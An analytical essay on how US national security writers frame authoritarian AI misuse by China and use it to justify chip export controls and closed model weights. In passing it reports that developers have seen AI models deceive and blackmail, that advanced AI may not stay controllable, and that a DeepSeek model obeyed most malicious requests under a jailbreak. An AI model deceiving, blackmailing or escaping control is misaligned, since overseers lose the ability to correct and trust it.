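# How US national security thinkers frame AI misuse by authoritarian states

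## What misuse do these writers fear from authoritarian states?

One influential group of writers in the American debate about artificial intelligence (AI) thinks the gravest political misuse of the technology comes from rival authoritarian states, above all China. Authoritarian misuse means an undemocratic government using AI to repress its own people or coerce other countries. These writers discuss the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) more than any other regime, and their fear of it underlies policies they recommend to Washington, from limits on chip sales to secrecy around the most capable AI systems.

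A few technical terms recur in the debate. Developers train an AI model on very large amounts of data rather than writing its rules by hand. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), while others keep them private (closed-weight models). Training and running a model both require computing power, or compute, which advanced chips supply. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

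### Who the writers are

The oldest of the four bodies of work comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created through a 2018 defense bill. The *Preface* to NSCAI's final report gives its legal mandate, which was to recommend ways of advancing AI to meet US national security and defense needs. Congress also asked about ethics and the risks of military use, but national competitiveness came first on the list. When the final report came out in March 2021, The Washington Times reported that members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce had picked the commissioners, and that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission. The 15 commissioners also included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon, whose companies sell computing. The Commission recommended $40 billion of federal money for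 AI research as a down payment on much more. Some of the people describing the threat from China therefore worked for firms likely to profit from the response, though that doesn't make the Commission's account wrong.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published the long essay *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024 to tell the wider public what he thought a few hundred people in San Francisco already understood. He called it strikingly plausible that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade.

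Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds frontier models and supplies AI to American defense and intelligence agencies. He has written two long, relevant essays: *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), mostly about the good AI could do, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), about its dangers.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank. Its main recent work on this subject is *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by Bill Drexel, about the stakes of the AI contest between China and the United States.

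### The ruler who no longer needs people

The central argument is that AI would remove a limit on repression if it replaced the people who carry it out. Every dictator so far has needed officials to watch the population, censors to suppress what it writes, and soldiers to shoot when ordered, and these people can refuse. Amodei argues that this dependence limits repression today because there is often a limit to how inhumane people are willing to be.

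Amodei describes four ways an authoritarian government could use AI. A powerful enough system could break into most computers, read and interpret the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Swarms of armed drones could follow individual citizens. Personal AI agents could deliver propaganda, using information gathered about their users over years to shape their opinions to suit the government. AI could also give the ruler strategic advice, a use Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

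In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner describes a future dictatorship that might never end. Its dictator has millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection, and loyal AIs that assess each citizen for dissent. Because he alone controls the machines, and they are programmed for complete obedience, coups and popular rebellions no longer threaten him. Past dictatorships all ended eventually, but superintelligence would remove nearly every way in which they did. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still correct its mistakes, which a permanent regime would prevent. His case does not rest on the superiority of American values.

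This argument is weaker than it looks in two places. The first is its assumption that AI will obey the dictator. Both men say elsewhere in the same works that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably obedient. Aschenbrenner calls control of systems much smarter than humans an unsolved problem, and Amodei lists deception and blackmail among the behaviors that developers have already seen. A dictator who cannot be sure of his robot police risks being betrayed by them, as rulers have been by their palace guards. A defender of the argument could reply that the problem is solvable, as Aschenbrenner believes, and that a drone that follows a citizen around need not be superintelligent.

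The argument also depends on how many people a ruler would still need. Amodei fears that "one or a handful of people" could run a drone army with no one else's cooperation. But a handful of people can still conspire against each other, and palace coups have always come from small groups of insiders. So the argument that AI would remove threats to a ruler seems to me stronger for mass revolt and soldiers refusing to fire than for betrayal at the top. Aschenbrenner's claim that a dictatorship could become permanent requires both kinds of threat to disappear.

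### From repression to conquest

These writers also argue that a regime leading in AI would be safe from defeat in war as well as safe at home. *Situational Awareness* compares such a lead to the one the American-led coalition held in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. On that assumption, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would give as large a military advantage as the coalition had in 1991, and if progress were fast enough, a few months might be enough. He thinks the advantage would hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors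 could find submarines and tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground.

The comparison is incomplete because the coalition's lead consisted of equipment that factories had already built and crews had trained on, whereas a lead in AI is at first a lead in ideas. Aschenbrenner suggests that robot factories could turn those ideas into hardware, and that on the shortest timelines hacking could provide an advantage without any factories. He also grants that unknown frictions could slow everything down. This part of the case therefore depends on how quickly research turns into hardware, and no historical example settles that.

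Amodei is less sure that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He also thinks a state might use surveillance and propaganda to take over another country without any clear moment at which a nuclear threat would make sense. In his view, defending against drones, hacking and propaganda would require similarly powerful AI, and because each generation of AI helps build the next, the leading country might gain a permanent advantage. He argues that repression at home combined with conquest abroad would result in a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He doesn't think a balance of power would fully solve the problem, because several evenly matched AI powers could each leave the others alone while crushing their own populations.

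He ranks the CCP first among the actors he worries about because China combines AI ability second only to America's with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that has already used AI to repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Democracies with strong AI rank second, other autocracies third, and AI companies fourth.

### A present abuse or a future one

NSCAI's fears are more concrete. Schmidt and Work, in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, call China's use of AI on its own population "a chilling precedent" and say that this use is spreading abroad. They describe the contest as one of values as well as power. NSCAI's *Final Report* adds direct threats to Americans from adversaries who harvest personal data to profile people's beliefs and behavior, and who use AI to improve disinformation and cyberattacks. NSCAI also warned that American forces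 could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Neither the letter nor the executive summary mentions robot police or permanent dictatorship, and a reader can accept their whole account of Chinese surveillance without believing that superintelligence is near.

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* falls between the two. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but saw "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and if anything he worried that it would favor autocrats, who want better propaganda and surveillance. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains and keeps a lead in AI. If they did, he was fairly hopeful that uncensored AI might give every dissident skilled advice on nonviolent resistance. By 2026 the emphasis had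 moved to what happens if democracies lose the lead, or if someone abuses it.

CNAS takes a broader view, treating repression as one of several matters on which the two rival powers' choices could set the pattern for everyone else. CNAS (2025) presented Drexel's report as a study of four areas beyond ordinary military and economic rivalry: the norms of conflict, the power of the state, bioethics, and catastrophic risks. The CNAS panel on the report covered surveillance states alongside autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering.

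The CCP's existing record, as Aschenbrenner describes it in *Situational Awareness*, includes a million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of Hong Kong, phone tracking, DNA databases, facial recognition, and police who haul in families because a child abroad went to a protest. He treats this record as evidence of the party's character. He admits that he does not know what the CCP intends and that it might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but he would not bet on it.

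### What the evidence on surveillance shows

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether AI helps autocrats keep control, using data on facial recognition in China. The four economists matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports of 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms. They found that police bought more of the technology in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation (a common measure of variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

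The economists also tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. A simple comparison of places with and without the technology would mislead, because police buy more of it where they expect unrest. Local weather alone is a poor predictor of unrest, but it is a better one on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, so the economists combined the two to estimate how much unrest to expect in each prefecture and quarter. They found that conditions equally favorable to unrest produced less of it where police had already built up more AI. A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of those conditions by about a quarter. The cut was about half where police had also bought surveillance cameras, while cameras without the AI had no such effect.

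Beraja and colleagues also checked whether well-run cities simply have both more technology and less unrest. If so, AI bought by public hospitals, banks and schools should have shown the same pattern, but it had no significant effect. This is a good check, but the main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent, though it meets the 5 percent standard once the analysis accounts for population. Because the stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not random, some unmeasured difference between prefectures could still account for part of the effect. The researchers warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

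One of their smaller findings bears on the argument about enforcers. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. The technology was replacing some of the officers who watch the public, but it was also creating work for people who interpret its output and who can still refuse orders. The process that Amodei and Aschenbrenner describe begins this way but goes much further.

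The study also found that repression helped the industry grow. Firms that won police contracts after local unrest were producing about 49 percent more software two years later, much of it for commercial customers, and became three times as likely to start exporting. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), the same economists collected 1,636 deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, but the United States was close behind with 215.

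Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no measurable tilt of this kind. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, and these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections. So the Commission was right about the spread of the technology and China's part in it. It is less certain that the imports caused the decline in elections, because a government trying to tighten its control would probably buy cameras and rig elections at the same time.

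Most of the trade, however, came from countries other than China and the United States. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy in Beraja and colleagues' data had signed 8.5 deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese exporters and 0.8 with American ones. The figures count deals regardless of size and rely heavily on company announcements, so they may miss some American sales that the firms preferred not to publicize. The economists repeated their comparisons without the United States and got very similar results. Still, a policy aimed only at China would not affect most of this market.

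A regime doesn't need to import surveillance technology. Developers in Moscow built Sfera, a system that lets metro passengers pay with their faces. Police have used it to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests, according to research described in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*.

All of these cases involve facial recognition software. Police can use it to identify who was in the square, but not to learn what a person thinks. The list of silent dissenters that Amodei imagines would need models that read and interpret private conversation on a national scale, and the economists' records end in 2021, before such models were in wide use. Their measurements support the claim that AI makes repression cheaper and somewhat more effective. The permanent dictatorship remains a forecast. It also depends on machines taking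 over nearly all of the enforcers' work and on a ruler being able to count on those machines to obey, neither of which purchasing records can show.

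## How does that fear support export controls on chips?

Most of these writers want to limit the chips China can buy because they fear Chinese misuse of AI. They reason that the worst kinds of repression and coercion would require frontier AI, which requires enormous amounts of compute. In their view, the United States and its allies control the supply of the advanced chips that provide this compute, so refusing to sell them to China can prevent the misuse, or at least delay it.

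Anthropic, Amodei's company, makes the whole argument in its policy paper *2028* (2026). It starts from the idea that AI could free a regime from its dependence on human enforcers. It then argues that Chinese developers already have talent, data and cheap energy, so a shortage of compute is what holds them back. In its view, better training methods would not make up for the shortage, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that produce those methods. It cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who complain of scarce compute and blame the export controls.

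The claim about supply holds only for the United States and its allies together. American firms no longer sell some equipment to Chinese chip factories. According to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, China would probably have needed decades to replace that equipment on its own. With Dutch or Japanese help, it might have needed only a year or two.

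### Two reasons for refusing a sale

A government can refuse to sell a chip because the buyer will use it to repress people, or because it wants the buyer's country to have fewer chips. Writers on the subject often conflate these reasons, but they lead to different rules. A government that doesn't want to supply repression needs an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Such a control would stop a sale to the police in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, but allow one to a hospital in Shanghai. Refusing to sell to the police makes moral sense even if they can buy a similar chip elsewhere. A government that wants to keep a general lead over China has to stop both sales, because the hospital's chips add to China's total, and this policy makes sense only if it helps preserve the lead.

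NSCAI cited evidence that a supercomputer used for mass surveillance in Xinjiang ran on American-made chips, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* (2021). NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) proposed that any firm selling very high-end chips to China should certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses, and report every quarter how many it had sold and to whom. The commissioners hoped these requirements would deter American firms from knowingly aiding abuses, without much harm to trade. They did not expect the requirements to keep chips from a determined adversary.

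NSCAI wanted to slow China down by controlling exports of the machines that make chips. Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and Dutch and Japanese companies build the best ones. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to share a policy of normally denying licenses to export the most advanced types to China. The goal was to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips. The commission thought controls on algorithms would fail because the algorithms were already widely available. It also warned that sweeping controls on general-purpose chips could do American industry more harm than good.

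Washington soon went further than NSCAI had asked. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists weakening Chinese AI and supercomputing among the controls' goals. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, then sold Chinese customers slightly slower chips that the rules did not cover. The Commerce Department judged these nearly as good for training AI models and widened the controls a year later, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

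One argument connects the two reasons. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that in a country short of chips, any extra supply frees up compute for someone else. If a harmless company buys American chips, it no longer needs Chinese ones, and the police can use those instead. A buyer's promise of good behavior would then do little to prevent repression, and anyone who wants to hinder repression would have a reason to favor a general US lead in AI. This is a good argument while chips are scarce, but it has no obvious limit, because it would also count against selling China anything else that saves its AI companies a scarce resource.

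### The entente strategy

The fullest case for a general lead is the entente strategy, which Amodei proposed in 2024 and credited to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use its lead, even a temporary one, both to pressure other countries and to offer them incentives.

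In Amodei's plan, the coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until even the worst of them would do better to give up the contest. He calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War.

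Chip controls support both parts of this plan. They protect the lead that the stick depends on, and they make the carrot more attractive, because a country that can't build its own frontier AI has more need of a share in someone else's.

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) says the strategy could bring democracy to China peacefully. A hostile reviewer in Current Affairs thought the strategy divided the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. A more practical problem is that the CCP, not the Chinese public, would decide whether to accept the offer. Citizens might gladly give up military competition in exchange for new medicines, but the party would be accepting permanent inferiority to a coalition that also hopes to break its censorship and help its dissidents. A ruler facing those terms might prefer to race harder or attack the coalition's supply chain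 while he still could. Amodei admits that the plan would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance rewards and penalties.

The defenses that Amodei proposed in 2026 do not include incentives. He argued that the United States should not sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the CCP, and called this perhaps the most important single step available. He compared such sales to giving North Korea nuclear weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the casings. His main reason is that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. This argument for delay depends on his forecast, because if powerful AI takes another 15 years, China may be making its own frontier chips by then.

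Fear of authoritarian misuse also seems to justify refusing chips to other autocracies. Amodei notes that some of them already have large data centers, often built by companies from democracies, and that their governments could seize these centers. He worries less about this because owning a data center does not enable a country to develop frontier models. But a government that only wants to watch its own people can run a model developed elsewhere.

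### Enforcing a ban

Much of CNAS's work on chips concerns enforcement. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) called existing controls "lackluster" as a stand-alone solution. Controls must be broad to be effective, but broad controls cost American firms sales, annoy partner countries and encourage manufacturers to do without American parts.

CNAS proposed building the rules into the chips. Each high-end AI chip would contain a security module that checks for approved software and, where the rules require one, a valid operating license. The license would be a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, so a smuggled chip would stop working when its key expired. A protected part of the chip could also let its owner prove certain facts to an outsider, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing sensitive data.

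Much of the technology already exists, and iPhones use similar mechanisms to block unauthorized apps. But commercial versions are not usually strong enough to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough. Such chips would make narrower end-use controls more practical, because Washington could allow a sale and cut the buyer off later. However, measuring how much a chip computes is easier than determining the purpose of the computation. Measurements from the hardware could be much the same whether a model is summarizing patients' records or dissidents' messages.

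CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) makes a simpler proposal. Software would let the owner of a controlled chip prove that the chip is not in China, and the Commerce Department could require regular proof as a condition of export. One way to prove this is to time a signal between the chip and a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Location checks would show which chips had gone missing and which exporter had sold them, though they would not stop a smuggler at the border.

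CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It produced these estimates by simulating smuggling routes based on known cases. On the middle estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training compute that China acquired that year. Some smugglers labeled their shipments as tea or toys. Smugglers probably made more from three reported cases than twice what the responsible US office spends on enforcement in a year.

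### Price and quantity

Even a perfectly enforced ban would fail if China could make enough good chips itself. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that it might, and by his figures the extra cost need not stop it. If manufacturing accounts for 20 percent of a chip's price and chips account for 55 percent of a data center's cost, then inefficient Chinese factories that tripled the manufacturing cost would make the data center 22 percent more expensive, with other costs unchanged.

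Manufacturing accounts for $20 of the price of a $100 chip, so if that cost triples, the chip costs $140. In a $100 million data center, the $55 million spent on chips rises by the same 40 percent, to $77 million, and the whole project costs $122 million. A government that thinks its survival depends on AI will not abandon the project over a 22 percent increase.

Aschenbrenner's calculation assumes that Chinese factories can make as many chips as the government wants to buy. Anthropic argues that they can't. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's production plans, which projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China cannot buy the best lithography machines, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. If these are what limit production, extra money will not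 quickly produce extra chips, and China might gain little even if Aschenbrenner's arithmetic is right.

However, the large gap in chip production has not led to a similar gap in AI. Anthropic itself says American models are only "at least several months" ahead. It blames the small lead on smuggling, Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, and their copying of American models. It argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington acted against all three, but it gives no calculation for that estimate. Chinese developers may also have learned to do more with fewer chips, in which case closing the loopholes would gain less time. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the evidence so far doesn't show how much each contributes.

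### The position in late 2026

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls on chips. CNAS reported in May 2026 that a Commerce Department rule allowed sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia AI chip, if exporters certified that the sales would not take manufacturing capacity away from the American market. CNAS doubted that anyone could honestly certify this, because old and new AI chips compete for the same factories and memory. When uncertainty about the rules held up H200 sales in March, Nvidia moved its capacity to newer chips that American companies had ordered. This argument for keeping chips at home is separate from the fear of authoritarian misuse, because it would apply to sales to any competitor, however well that competitor treated its citizens.

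A new interim rule on November 16, 2026, addressed foreign data centers, according to CNAS (2026). Anthropic had complained in May that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The controls on chipmaking tools also have a large gap. The Netherlands bars exports of the most advanced lithography machines to China, but the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* documents that toolmakers have kept selling China vast quantities of slightly less advanced equipment.

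Washington has also used controls as a bargaining tool. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, in November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule extending restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, and in return China suspended new controls on rare earths. If the US government believed its controls were preventing a permanent dictatorship, it presumably would not trade them for rare earths.

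China is still far behind in compute. Anthropic cites a study estimating that, if the US tightens its restrictions, America will have roughly 11 times more compute than China's AI sector. Chinese developers have also been slow to give up American chips. CNAS found that just two of the 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Anthropic also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. As long as Chinese companies depend on American chips, stricter enforcement of export controls could slow them down.

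### Does denying chips help?

Chip controls can do little about the surveillance that already exists. Chinese police bought the facial recognition systems in Beraja and colleagues' data before the 2022 controls, and those systems do not need frontier AI. Anthropic replies that frontier models will make surveillance cheaper and more pervasive. Reading a whole country's private messages would also take a great many chips, so a shortage could limit how many people a regime can watch closely. This is a reasonable case for the controls as a guard against future abuses, but not as a remedy for the present ones, which these writers cite to show what the CCP is like.

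The controls might also help China in the long run by forcing its companies to buy from Huawei, which gains money and experience from every order. Supporters answer that China would have built up its own chip industry anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that China wanted to stop depending on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the American controls expanded. But that doesn't show how quickly it would have succeeded while its companies could still buy Nvidia's chips. Whether the controls are worth this risk depends largely on when AI becomes decisive, because China loses compute immediately, whereas a stronger Huawei takes years to emerge. The trade makes sense for someone who expects powerful AI by 2028, but probably not for someone who expects it in 2045.

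Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects to the race itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the entente is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He says nobody knows how to control the kind of AI the coalition would be hurrying to build, so the winner could lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else.

Anthropic thinks a close race is more dangerous than one with a large lead. With a rival only months behind, companies feel pressure to skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead eases the pressure on both, but that helps only if those ahead use the time to be careful. American companies also race one another, and in the future Anthropic hopes for, their lead over China is still growing in 2028. A lead of 12 to 24 months also falls within the range that Aschenbrenner expects to bring overwhelming military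 superiority. If Chinese leaders believe him, they have a reason to act before the gap opens.

Some advocates of these controls would profit from them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs more chips than it can get. CNAS reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in four months and that the company had to tighten customers' usage limits at peak hours. A ban on sales to China would weaken its competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. Nvidia has the opposite interest, and the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, accuses it of saying anything to keep selling. These financial interests are a reason to be careful with numbers that come only from an interested party, including the 12 to 24 month lead, but they don't settle whether the controls are justified.

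Supporters of controls generally say that they still want to cooperate with China. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* opposed cutting most research ties, partly because 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese doctoral students who come to American universities stay after graduating. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and thinks they would go best if America had a large lead. CNAS has the most concrete suggestion, that the hardware used to enforce export rules could also let countries check whether others are keeping an agreement on training large models. But this would work only on chips that contain the hardware. If the United States sells China no chips, as Amodei wants, Chinese companies will train their models on Huawei chips, and American inspectors won't be able to check them this way unless Beijing agrees to build similar hardware into them.

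## How does it support keeping model weights closed?

Chip controls would achieve much less if China could copy finished American models. Anyone who gets hold of a frontier model's weights can use the model without paying to train it, so people who fear what the CCP would do with powerful AI have a reason to keep the weights out of its hands.

"Closed weights" can refer to three policies. A developer can guard its weights against theft, or it can decline to publish them, so that outsiders use the model only through the developer's servers. A government can also legally restrict the transfer of weights abroad. Someone can support one of these policies without the others. For example, Meta published the weights of its Llama models but still had unreleased work to guard, and a company that publishes no weights may still object when the US government restricts which foreigners it can serve.

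Aschenbrenner wants developers to guard frontier weights and not publish them, and he expects the government will eventually enforce both. Anthropic keeps its own weights private and wants Washington to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models. NSCAI finished its work in 2021, before open weights became a major dispute. It regarded open research as an American strength, though it wanted universities better protected against espionage.

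CNAS's position is harder to classify. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), its analyst Paul Scharre projected that by around 2030 developers might train frontier models with about 1,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Few companies could afford that, but better chips and algorithms would keep lowering the cost of matching any given model, so others would catch up later. If he is right, keeping weights closed can delay the spread of a dangerous ability but can't prevent it.

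### Stealing a model

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner makes the fullest argument for guarding weights. A thief who copies the file gets the model without paying to develop it, which Aschenbrenner expects to eventually cost trillions of dollars. He admits that stealing GPT-4 would not have helped China much without the know-how behind it, but he thinks theft becomes dangerous once a model can do the work of an AI researcher. China could then run many copies of the stolen model to design better ones, even if its own developers had been far behind. America would lose its lead, and both countries would race toward superintelligence with no time to check that their systems were safe.

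But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. If China had much less compute, it could run fewer automated researchers than the United States, which might keep pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner worries about theft partly because he thinks China could build data centers faster than the United States. Someone who thinks the chip controls are working should still consider the theft of a single model very serious, but less catastrophic than he does.

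He reported that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best defended leading developer, rated its own security at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Stopping North Korea would take level 3, and level 4 would give a developer some chance against the most capable states. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks, strict vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He doubted that companies would do this voluntarily, because a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security falls behind its American rivals, even though the country gains if they all accept it.

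### Stealing the method

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought training methods were a more urgent secret than model weights. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, two years of secret progress would be worth 10 times as much compute and four years 100 times as much, and he put the value of keeping the secrets in that range. He also guessed that chip controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold, so one year of leaked methods would roughly cancel out the controls' effect.

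Aschenbrenner expected developers to run short of text to train on, and thought the most valuable secrets would be ways around that shortage. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the successful ones. These methods are hard to guard because an employee can memorize them and take them to a rival. But he argued that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough, and that trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

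Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so they turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed their project. But very few laboratories could have corrected the German error, whereas thousands of researchers in China and America now test ideas for training AI, and any of them may rediscover what a company hides.

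In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the CCP within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and no theft on that scale has become public, although a successful one might well stay secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method for training a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of this kind. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek needed espionage to do this. When Anthropic explained in May 2026 how Chinese companies keep up, it did not list stolen weights among the reasons.

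Aschenbrenner's view of how much algorithms matter has held up better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses his figures to show that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. Reinforcement learning can produce gains of this kind.

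Kaplan's account is in some tension with Anthropic's May paper, which attributed most past gains to more compute. The two cover different periods, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But if a company with the right methods can reach the frontier with fairly little training compute, those methods are well worth stealing.

### Publishing a model

Aschenbrenner argues against open release in a footnote to *The Project*, a later chapter of his essay. If American developers published a superintelligent model, the CCP would get it for free, and could then build more data centers and take fewer precautions. Rogue states and terrorists would also get whatever weapons the model could design. He compares open release to abolishing government, which he thinks is more likely to lead to tyranny than freedom.

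He makes an exception for models a couple of years behind the frontier, which he wants developers to release so that the benefits spread. The delay makes sense if the worry is China, because a rival gains little from a model it can already match. The delay does less to protect against terrorists, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus can still do so two years later. Releasing it is safe only if defenses have improved in the meantime.

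Anthropic worries about existing models because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for hacking or for help with biological and chemical weapons. It cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that publishing the weights made them weak. Keeping American weights closed also would not take DeepSeek's off the internet.

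In the best-known military case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's license banned military use, but a license is no substitute for keeping the weights private, because Meta could not enforce the ban once the researchers had them.

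It shows much less about whether keeping the weights closed would have weakened the Chinese army. The model was small and outdated, and the researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. Anthropic itself reports that the army now buys Chinese systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. With those alternatives, the army would lose little if Meta stopped publishing weights.

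### Copying through the front door

Keeping weights private does not stop a rival from learning from a model's answers. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions, records the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts and calls it industrial espionage. It wants Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal, and American companies to share information about attacks with one another and the government.

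Anthropic's evidence that distillation matters to China is mostly testimony. It cites a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" for the country's AI companies, and a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to object, since it sells the product being copied. Still, if distillation works as well as Anthropic thinks, the company has to control who can query the model as well as guard the weights.

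### From controlling weights to controlling access

The US government was slow to restrict weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found too little evidence to justify limits on open-weight models. It recommended monitoring their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing tools.

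In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. A company might therefore have needed a license to send a model's weights to a foreign data center, but not to publish them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

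Kaplan's figures suggest that the rule would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees the same problem with proposed treaties that would police AI by monitoring large data centers. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more compute. A threshold might still catch those, but developers can now do a lot with less compute than that.

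The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to publish weights because officials hoped the rest of the world would build on American models. Like Aschenbrenner, they wanted to beat China, but they drew the opposite conclusion about openness.

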